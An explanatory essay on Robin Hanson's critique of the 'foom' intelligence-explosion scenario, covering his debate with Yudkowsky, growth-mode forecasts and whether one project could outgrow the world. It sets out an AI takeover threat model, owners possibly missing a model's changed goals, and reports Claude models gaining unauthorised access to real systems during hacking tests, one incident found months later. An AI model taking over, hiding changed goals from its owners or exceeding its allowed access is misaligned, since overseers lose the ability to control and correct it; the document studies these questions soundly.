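# Robin Hanson's critique of the "foom" assumption in rationalist thinking about AI risk

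## The scenario Hanson disputes and what it assumes

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making very capable AI safe. In the late 2000s both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people reason badly and how they might do better. In 2009 Yudkowsky started a second site, LessWrong, and a network of readers and writers, the rationalist community, grew up around the two blogs. Yudkowsky was then one of the few people writing about the dangers of advanced AI, and the community took up the subject largely from him.

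Since 2008, Hanson has disputed one part of that picture, nicknamed "foom". In a foom, or local intelligence explosion, one AI system that starts small improves itself so fast that it soon outmatches the rest of the world combined. It does this through recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in ability makes the system better at producing the next. Late in the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky said that AI development would probably bring a fast, local jump in capability, taking weeks or hours instead of years or decades and leaving one system far smarter than anything else around. Most of the dispute is about whether the jump would be local. A single project captures the rapid growth in a local takeoff, whereas in a global takeoff the growth may be just as rapid but spreads across many firms and systems that trade with and copy one another.

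Hanson and Yudkowsky argued this out in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, with guest posts by the economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman. They debated it again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong's reference page on the dispute, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. MIRI then published the posts as a book of the same name (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with a transcript of the 2011 debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson restated his position in 2014, 2017 and 2022. After ChatGPT had alarmed many people, he did so twice more, in a March blog post, *AI risk, again* (2023), and an April essay for the magazine Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023).

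### The scenario step by step

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. The company spends millions using the tools to improve one another over many rounds. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main gains to itself and continues until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this company had even a tiny chance of success. A few days later, he asked why, if the UberTool plan is not reasonable, it is reasonable to expect the same thing of a small team of AI minds, or of a single one.

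Yudkowsky answered, in a comment that he and Hanson reprinted, that the firm would need something of the same order as the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He added that farming was really too low a standard. So he also set a very high standard, but he thought self-improving AI would meet it.

In 2017 Hanson described the AI version in more detail. It runs as follows.

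1. A small team works with a single AI system. The resources and abilities of both are tiny on a global scale.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, meaning its overall design, and applies it. The system performs far better.
3. The team and its improved AI can now find several related innovations quickly, and each of these raises performance again.
4. Over the same short period the rest of the world, including every other AI team, improves much less.
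5. With all the innovations in place, the system outperforms the rest of the world put together in at least one key task. The task might be theft, which here means taking resources from others while stopping them from taking any back. Or it might be innovation, the system's ability to make itself better at a wide range of mental work. Either way its resources grow quickly, and in effect it takes over the world.

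All of this happens within hours to months. Hanson compared the winning team to the first group to build an atomic bomb, if that group had also had enough other resources to conquer the world with it.

He allowed for a variant that doesn't depend on a brilliant secret insight. The system might instead grow until a threshold effect or an economy of scale sets in, so that a somewhat larger system has disproportionately greater abilities. A project could get there by being the first to build something big enough, and its rivals might know exactly what it had done and still be too late.

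Hanson agrees with much of what people worried about AI believe. He accepts that machines will eventually be very smart, perhaps much smarter than people, and that a world full of them could grow and innovate far faster than ours does. In a passage from *AI risk, again* that a critic quotes in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he extrapolates from the history of economic growth and expects the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which output might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years today. That current rate amounts to growth of a little under 5 percent a year. If output doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. In the Quillette essay, he also takes seriously a fairly sudden switch to an AI-dominated economy, in which people who own no AI-related assets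 would lose their wages and, without charity or insurance, might starve.

Hanson rejects the further claim that a team small on a global scale could quickly become vastly better at improving its own abilities than everyone else combined, including similar AI teams. Someone can expect superhuman machines within a few years, and explosive growth after them, without believing this claim.

The claim depends on how far the best competitor in a contest can pull ahead of the others. In the 2008 posts, Hanson named more than a dozen factors that decide this. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones (he called this "lumpy design"), or if past wins help a competitor to win again. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if firms need inputs from each other. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and proposed more. Of these, he cared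 most about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet while talented teams of toolmakers had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs would enjoy more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools, a disagreement that anticipated much of the next fifteen years of argument.

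### Six assumptions and their product

The 2017 account describes only how one system gets far ahead in power. In his 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson extended his critique to what would have to be true for that system to kill everyone. As he tells it, the feared scenario requires six things.

- The advance is very lumpy: a single new method of self-improvement far faster than any before it.
- It is broad. It works across a very wide range of tasks, and over many orders of magnitude of gain.
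- One project keeps it secret for a long time.
- The AI becomes an agent, a system that acts generally to achieve its own goals, where before it was a tool under someone's control.
- The AI's goals change radically as it grows.
- The owners, who test and monitor a very profitable and powerful product, do not notice.

Hanson argued that technological advances rarely come in large jumps, rarely are broadly useful, and rarely stay secret for long, and that a technology with all three properties is rarer still. He thought it far from obvious that capable AIs naturally turn into agents or that their values typically change much, and quite unlikely that their owners would miss such a change. He put the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent".

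If the six assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance that all six hold would be 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. With a one-in-three chance for each, it would be 1/729, or about 0.14 percent. These made-up numbers show that the total can be very small even when no single step is absurd. But almost any detailed story, including ones that came true, looks improbable when someone divides it into enough steps. So it matters a lot whether all the steps are necessary and whether they are independent.

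At least one of these assumptions, that the AI's values change, looks unnecessary. An AI could have had slightly wrong goals from the beginning but done little damage because it was weak. If it then became very powerful with the same goals, the danger would be the same. Without this assumption, five remain. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1/32, or about 3 percent. The assumption about agents has also become more plausible since 2023, because developers now deliberately build systems that carry out long chains of actions on real computers. It is less clear whether these systems have goals of their own in the general sense Hanson meant.

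Treating the assumptions as independent is the bigger problem. The chance that a chain of events all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second *given* the first, and so on. Suppose each of the five remaining assumptions has a 50 percent chance considered alone, but each one after the first has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20 percent. It would be about 3 percent if the assumptions were independent, and 50 percent if they were always all true or all false.

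There are decent reasons to think that if one of these assumptions holds, others are more likely to hold too. Yudkowsky's recursivity, if it is real, would cause several of them, because a system that got much better at AI research in general would produce gains that were both sudden and broad. Speed also makes secrecy easier. Hanson's historical point is about technologies that one project kept secret for a long time, whereas a project that needs only a few weeks would have to keep its secret only that long. Owners are also less likely to notice something that happens quickly. But a broad and very profitable advance would be harder to keep secret, because it is the kind that rivals try hardest to copy and that employees take with them when they leave.

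On balance, the assumptions seem positively correlated enough that simply multiplying their probabilities would be misleading. That helps the case for foom less than it might seem, because the whole scenario can't be more likely than its least likely part. Hanson gave a number only for the whole scenario, and said only that very lumpy advances are "quite rare". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a sufficiently lumpy advance inside one project is one in fifty. Then the chance of foom is at most 2 percent, however likely the other assumptions are after that advance. For Hanson's "much less than one percent" to be right, the other assumptions together would need well under an even chance once the advance had happened. His figure therefore depends both on how rare such advances are and on how doubtful the remaining steps are after one occurs.

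### Whether the owners would notice

Unlike most of the scenario's assumptions, the one about inattentive owners can now be checked against some direct evidence. Hanson argued in the Quillette essay that large organisations supply most AIs, and that they monitor and test them in great detail because doing so is cheap and because they are liable for any harm the AIs cause. He conceded that an AI might behave well in ordinary situations and deceive people when it could get away with it. He answered that a human employee might do the same, which is why employers test for deception and watch more closely when circumstances change fast.

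Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, bad goals that show up across most situations) is very unlikely to exist in its models without its knowledge. It admits several limitations, including that the models might have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. This last possibility is close to the radical change that Hanson thought improbable.

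In October, three staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training (the training meant to give a model good values). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk had there been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

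The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was light. They worked only from the internal version of the report and could not search for hidden misalignment themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review gives reason to be less confident than Hanson was that a careful owner would notice a change in a model's values, though it is not evidence that any such change has gone unnoticed.

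Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a batch, and staff found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious.

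Hanson could fairly cite this as owners behaving the way he predicted. Few products get scrutiny on the scale of 481 million records, and Anthropic disclosed what it found. But some seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery, and in the scenario he describes the whole takeover takes hours to months. The second pass of the search also relied on Claude to judge Claude, which works only if the reviewing model is trustworthy. A complete change of goals might well be easier to spot than one rare event among millions, unless the system was hiding it. Hanson's comparison with human employees is weakest in that case, because employers and employees are roughly equal in ability, whereas in a foom the AI would soon surpass its owner.

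The finding that risk was low because the models were limited also goes out of date quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

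## Judging AI forecasts by the outside view

Hanson bases his low odds for foom mostly on how growth and innovation have gone in the past. Psychologists call this style of forecasting the outside view. A forecaster who takes the outside view of a project asks how similar projects, called the reference class, turned out. The forecaster mostly sets aside the project's plan, its obstacles and how it might unfold, which are the focus of the inside view.

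The outside view has a good record in everyday planning. Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes some of the experiments. People who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only had to name a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they remembered doing in the past. They would have forecast better by relying on those memories instead of their plans.

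Hanson has applied the outside view to AI by extrapolating from earlier jumps in the rate of growth and by insisting on analysing AI with concepts that have already proved useful on other subjects.

### Earlier jumps in growth

Hanson made the first kind of argument in June 2008, in a blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, and an IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He divided history into growth modes, long periods when brains, populations or economies doubled at a fairly steady rate.

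| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million years ago | about 30 million years (brain size) | |
| Foraging | about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years (population) | about 120 times |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years (population and output) | about 250 times |
| Industry | in the 1700s | about 15 years (output) | about 60 times |

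Each switch took much less time than the old mode needed to double once. Hanson's projection assumes that the next switch will resemble the last two. A 60-fold speed-up would cut the economy's doubling time from today's 15 years to about three months, and a 250-fold speed-up would cut it to about three weeks. Hanson's own figure in both pieces was a week to a month, which is faster than his ratios allow, since a doubling time of one week would require a jump of nearly 800-fold.

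The switch would be quick. Hanson calculated that if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. He also thought it might come soon. By his count, the economy doubled nine times under foraging and seven times under farming, and had doubled ten times under industry by 2008. If the industrial era lasted 16 doublings, as the era of animal brains did, the next switch would come around 2075.

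This is a lot to infer from two reasonably documented jumps and one very speculative one, especially when the quantity that doubles changes from row to row. Hanson didn't put great weight on it. In the 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he gave a probability between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had.

The projection also doesn't show whether the growth will be local, so someone could accept all of Hanson's arithmetic and still expect foom. Its figures are totals for the whole world, and the world economy could double every month whether one company or a million produced the growth.

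To judge who gains, Hanson used a different trend, which he described in *History of Transition Inequality*. The first humans replaced almost everyone else, and at some points at most a few thousand people were the ancestors of everyone now alive. The first farmers also did well, but less so. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have contributed about 20 to 50 percent of the later population, and the rest came from locals who copied them. Western Europe's share of the world's population fell from about 18 percent in 1500 to about 4 percent today. Hanson estimated that starting the industrial revolution raised Western Europeans' relative number of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

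Hanson suggested three reasons why the first movers' advantage had shrunk. Fewer generations now pass during each doubling, so a lineage has less time to crowd out the others before they catch up. People can now copy a new idea, whereas earlier lineages that lacked it could only die out and be replaced by those that had it. And groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain, for example, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained more relative to everyone else. He therefore expected only moderate inequality in the next transition.

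This second trend is more relevant to foom than the first, but also easier to attack. A commenter on the post objected that power is what matters, and that counting descendants is a poor way to measure it. Western European states ruled much of the world for a time without leaving many more descendants there. Hanson acknowledged that his first reason is sensitive to changes in generation times, and a computer can copy a program in minutes. The other two reasons depend on ideas continuing to leak and groups continuing to need each other, which people who expect foom deny.

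### Concepts that have worked elsewhere

By November 2008 Hanson was relying less on extrapolation. In posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky that month, he described the choice between outside and inside views as a choice of abstractions. An abstraction keeps some details of a thing and drops the rest. Someone caught in a lightning storm might think of a hammer as a long object that conducts electricity, while someone packing a tool kit might think only of its volume and mass. Both descriptions are useful because people have applied them to many other objects and know what follows from them.

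Hanson thought it far too easy to invent new abstractions for events that nobody can observe yet. He believed concepts should be tested on nearby cases, where mistakes show up, before being applied to distant ones. For AI, he wanted to use economists' concepts for studying growth, because thousands of researchers had spent decades checking them against data and one another. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own, such as "optimization power" (roughly, the ability to hit a very small target among a vast number of possibilities), which few others had tried to use.

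Hanson used the UberTool company, which planned to improve its tools in secret until it could dominate most industries, to apply this rule. He moved the foom story from AI to business, where people have many more settled expectations. Investors have seen a lot of plans like UberTool's and know that they usually fail.

He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart knew in some detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that worked on them for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. The team was as well placed as any has been to race ahead by improving its own tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team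 broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart had failed for lack of a few key insights. He thought that traveling forward in time to see modern software wouldn't have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, and a small team can't supply them all, however good its main idea is.

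Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but for different reasons. He argued that most of the work of invention happens in parts of the brain that a computer mouse can't improve. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is fighting with the typewriter, a tool he expected to make people 20 percent better at writing would make them only 2 percent better. Engelbart's team also got nearly all its technology from outside. A group that produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, and becomes 50 percent more productive, speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky thought things would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work done by the outside world.

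The Engelbart case is good evidence that a team of humans with excellent tools doesn't get far ahead of the rest of the world, but both men believed that, so the case can't settle their dispute. Hanson saw AI as another case of the same kind. He asked why Yudkowsky called a change "recursive" only when it altered the design of a mind, since many ordinary innovations also make further innovation easier. Yudkowsky saw the human brain as the bottleneck in Engelbart's project and thought AI would remove that bottleneck.

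### Reference class tennis and the Lucas critique

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the outside view since at least 2005, when Yudkowsky argued in a mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought a real outside view requires a dozen or so past attempts at pretty much the same thing. Otherwise people look for a reference class after they already have an answer in mind. Hanson thought looser comparisons could still be useful. He proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and checking how often the predictions came true. Yudkowsky replied that this class was biased too, because Hanson had chosen it with a good idea of what he would find.

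Yudkowsky later called this problem "reference class tennis". Hanson compared self-improving AI to farming and industry, and predicted a worldwide acceleration. A LessWrong user called taw compared it to religious and political beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true, and predicted that nothing would happen. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and predict an enormous break with the past. All three comparisons sound reasonable. In the homework case, the only obvious class is past assignments, and there are many of them, as similar to the next assignment as they are to each other.

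Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of using the outside view to end the argument. In a June 2008 post, Hanson had written that people cling to inside views because they like to show off what they know, and had warned readers that they would hear "excuses" for why AI was an exception. Yudkowsky thought this made any argument about how AI works look like a character flaw.

In the comments, Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on the details of Yudkowsky's case, so it was unfair to say he wanted to stop the discussion. He described outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views tend to use surface features that many people already find useful, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference. What matters is how well grounded the features are. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to halt the conversation, but maintained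 that he had done so in the June post. The post did do this, at least in tone, though Hanson's later conduct is hard to fault on this point.

Hanson made a more modest claim in a 2013 post, *Foom Debate, Again*. He denied that farming and industry were the "one true analogy" and called past transitions a useful but weak starting point. He argued that dozens of factors that affect growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and most factors don't have such an effect. This claim is easier to defend than the projection of doubling times, but Yudkowsky can still argue that self-redesign is an unusually powerful factor.

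Yudkowsky's best objection, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), uses an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. While the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, economists had noticed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low, and vice versa. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a regularity can fail when someone changes the conditions that produced it, and that forecasters should model the underlying causes.

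Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power roughly every 18 months. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at a constant speed. If they had run on the computers they designed, the first doubling would have taken 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on, and the total would never have exceeded 36 months. Yudkowsky used these numbers, which he didn't believe, to show that faster engineers should produce faster progress, and that anyone who simply extends the old curve is assuming that they won't.

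This is a strong argument against extending a trend past the point where AIs do the research. It is weaker against Hanson's growth modes, because he was extrapolating from the typical size of past jumps in growth, and each of those jumps already involved a change in the causes of growth. But he had only two or three examples and no established theory of why the jumps should be similar in size, so there is little reason to expect the next one to fall in the same range.

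One problem with Hanson's insistence on vetted concepts is that someone must decide what counts as vetted. When Yudkowsky pressed him for an example, Hanson pointed to his own 1998 model of an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that the workers become cheaper but never think faster than humans, and asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped being standard. Hanson replied that simple growth models combine the number, speed and training of workers into a single quantity of labour, and he accepted that a model could treat speed separately for research. He didn't offer a general criterion. He also admitted that observers who knew only the Earth's history before humans might not have had good enough concepts to anticipate what humans would do. If self-improving AI is as new as humans were, his method could fail in the same way.

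### A forecast of two to four centuries

Hanson used the outside view to forecast AI itself in *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 post that he kept adding to until 2017. He had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and had just been to a conference for AI researchers who use probability. He guessed that in the previous 20 years the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few others at the conference with 20 years in the field roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries, at current rates of progress.

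Over the next five years, Hanson put the same question to experts he met. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, collects many of their responses in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. Some of the answers imply very different dates.

| Expert and field | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Time for the whole distance at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | 100 years |
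| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 200 years |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 years |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | under 1% | over 2,000 years |
| Thore Husfeldt, explanations that humans can understand | under 0.5% | over 4,000 years |

In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought that AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

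Progress has been much faster than Hanson forecast. At the rate he estimated, AI in late 2026 would have covered only about 9 to 17 percent of the distance from its 1992 level to human-level ability. The most impressive demonstration he saw at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated 27 percent of its sentences as true, and 8 percent as describing something important in the video. General-purpose models now describe videos routinely, write working software and do research-level mathematics. AI still falls short in some fields, and robots are clumsier than people at many tasks, but 17 percent is implausibly low as an overall figure.

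Much of the error came from the measure. "Distance to human level" has no units, and an expert who says 5 percent is reporting an impression. Hanson also asked people about their own subfields as researchers had conceived them 20 years earlier, with the good reason of stopping them from picking areas that had happened to do well. But he was therefore adding up progress on separate problems, and a single kind of system, trained on huge amounts of text, then advanced on many of them at once.

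The choice of experts mattered just as much. Hanson had mostly asked veterans. AI Impacts applied the same arithmetic to a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers and got human-level AI in 2056. When it used only the people with at least 20 years in their subfield, it got 2162. Two-thirds of those surveyed in 2016 said that progress was accelerating, compared with 44 percent of the people who answered that question for Hanson.

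A fault in the method is that it assumes progress will continue at a constant rate. If the field had covered 5 percent of the distance by 2012, and then covered twice as much in each five-year period as in the one before, it would finish in about 26 years instead of 380. Hanson did say "at current rates of progress", but several of the experts he asked later told him that the rate was changing. In 2016 Henry Kautz reported a noticeable acceleration in language over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault reported one in robotics.

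In Hanson's own history of growth, long steady periods end abruptly, so he had reason to be wary of assuming a constant rate of progress in AI. He could still assume one because he expected the next jump to come from emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, which he thought might arrive within a century while ordinary AI research continued slowly. Instead, ordinary AI research sped up within a few years of his forecast.

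## Could one project outgrow the rest of the world?

Hanson could be wrong about how soon AI progress would speed up and still be right that no single project would capture most of the gains. He argued this most fully in 2014, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined a project whose AI reaches the level of one human, then takes over most of the work of improving itself, and finally matches all of humanity. He thought this was more likely to take minutes, months or a few years than decades. Hanson complained that in 300 pages Bostrom hardly discussed how one project could improve so much faster than everyone else.

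### Thousands of modules

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, parts that each do some smaller job well. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Hanson pointed out that modules could produce this pattern without a single underlying ability. If each task draws on many modules from a common stock, any two tasks will share some of them, and a person whose shared modules are good will do better at both.

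A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. Innovation involves many mental tasks, so a project would need much better versions of most of the relevant modules to out-innovate the world. Hanson thought this was far more work than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could do. He compared Bostrom's reader to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

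Hanson doubted that a better architecture could get around this by improving everything at once. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. Getting many details right mattered more, and most advances in software seemed to come only after hardware got cheaper.

The remaining possibility is feedback, in which better software makes it easier to write better software. But if this helps everyone about equally, it gives no one a lead. If a project has a thousandth of the world's ability to improve software and everyone's ability grows tenfold, the project still has a thousandth. To match everyone else combined, its ability would have to grow about a thousand times as much as theirs. The project could keep its improvements to itself, but then it would lose the revenue from selling them.

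To outgrow the rest of the world, a project would also have to stop its tricks from leaking. Information leaks and shared standards do the most to shrink a leader's advantage, out of the factors Hanson listed in 2008. They reinforce each other, because a leaked trick is much more useful to a rival whose system has the same basic design.

The weakest part of Hanson's argument is the idea that people have to build or improve the modules more or less one by one. A language model learns thousands of skills from a single training process, and a better process improves many of them together. Hanson didn't expect this. In 2008 he admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. He predicted that AIs would be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing, and he dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level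 intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on modules, though. A better training process still gives one project a lasting lead only if the others can't get it too.

### A few deep insights

Yudkowsky thought that a handful of ideas separated the AI of 2008 from a superhuman system. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn looked for testable predictions in the debate and found that Yudkowsky put the number of insights at about ten in one place and at one or two important ones in another. Yudkowsky also guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. On this view, a small team that found the missing ideas would not need vast hardware or thousands of contributors.

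Yudkowsky's main evidence was that humans had become far more capable than chimpanzees. The human brain is about four times as big, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Once humans had the right brain architecture, they outcompeted animals that had been accumulating their own skills for millions of years longer. Hanson thought humans had become powerful by using language to accumulate culture. He argued that a group of people with somewhat better brains, living alone in a forest, would still be outcompeted by ordinary humans with the rest of civilization behind them.

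The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is decent evidence that a modest change in design can matter enormously, but much weaker evidence that a single project would keep the gains to itself. All humans got the new brain architecture, and they constantly copied each other. Chimpanzees couldn't copy that architecture, whereas a rival AI company can read a paper or hire someone who worked on the original system.

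Yudkowsky replied that improvements, and the further gains they led to, would stay in the system that made them. In 2008 almost every ambitious AI project had its own design, and he thought it would be much easier for a system to change its own code than to sell the change to a system written differently. Even two AIs of the same design might struggle to exchange what they had learned. If each had formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, they would in effect think in different languages. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as designs for cars and most other technologies had, which would make sharing easier.

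Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind. It reached a superhuman level at Go in a few days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of knowledge Hanson supposedly saw as the barrier to rapid gains. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge.

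Go suits this kind of learning unusually well, because the rules are exact and every game has a clear winner. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map, needed records of human games to get started. Language models start from a large share of everything people have written, which is content in Hanson's sense. But developers then train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, and it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Nobody would have expected this mixture from either man's position in 2008.

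Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, defended the small-project scenario again in 2025. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI rather than from language models. It would be built around a fairly simple learning algorithm, like the one he thinks the human cortex uses, since people with more or less the same brains worked out language, science and industry with no one to teach them. Such an AI might need surprisingly little hardware. Byrnes guessed that once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 30 more person-years of research or less, leaving rivals little time to react.

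Byrnes thinks today's large AI companies are building the wrong thing, so their behaviour can't refute his view, and the view is hard to test. Language models have become much more capable since he wrote. That makes a different approach less likely to succeed first, though the models might help someone find one. A simple algorithm is also easy to steal, so a project whose whole secret fits in a few pages of code would keep its lead only until an outsider saw them.

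### Scoring the 2008 debate

1a3orn used only the published book of the debate, to avoid picking out each man's best or worst remarks. 1a3orn chose predictions on which strong evidence had since come in, mostly ones made more than once, and asked which man's follower would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
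| Which would come first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a little | Yudkowsky |
| Could AIs easily exchange what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would one project's improvements help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |
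| Would a few big insights be enough? | Yes | No, it would take many small ones | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better than Yudkowsky, but that a reader who weighted the topics differently could judge them about level or put Hanson far ahead. On insights, the result depends on what exactly was predicted. AI has progressed through many small improvements, which favours Hanson, but the networks that now do so many different things are simple, which favours Yudkowsky.

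Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagreed about whether AI systems can readily share what they learn. One wrote that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed close to impossible, and another that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Others replied that engineers can average the numerical weights of two networks if both began from the same partly trained network, and can train one model on another's outputs.

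The objectors seem right about Yudkowsky's literal claim, since developers rarely transplant what one large model has learned directly into another. But for foom it matters whether rivals can catch up, and they can do that without any transplant by using the published methods, training on the leader's outputs and hiring its staff. Almost all the leading systems now use variants of one design, the transformer, so most improvements to it would help everyone. 1a3orn was therefore right to favour Hanson on the point that bears on locality.

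Another commenter judged Yudkowsky clearly more accurate about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson clearly more accurate about computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This is probably fairer than an overall score, because Yudkowsky did better at predicting what AI would be like and Hanson at predicting the industry.

### Algorithms and hardware

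The verdict on computing power has held up least well of those in Hanson's favour. It rested mostly on the years from 2012 to 2020, when, by one commenter's figures, algorithms became about 44 times more efficient while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold.

More recently the balance has changed, at least at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

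This makes it easier to imagine a small project close to the leaders. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that it undermines plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous systems might soon need less hardware than the monitors look for. Another LessWrong user replied that Kaplan's claim covers most of the models, and that the strongest may well have used more.

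Still, a good desktop from 2008, doing perhaps 50 billion operations a second, would need about 60 million years to do 10^26 operations. Yudkowsky was talking about what the best possible design could do, and about running a mind, which takes far less computation than training one. But a small project has to find a design and train the system before it can run it.

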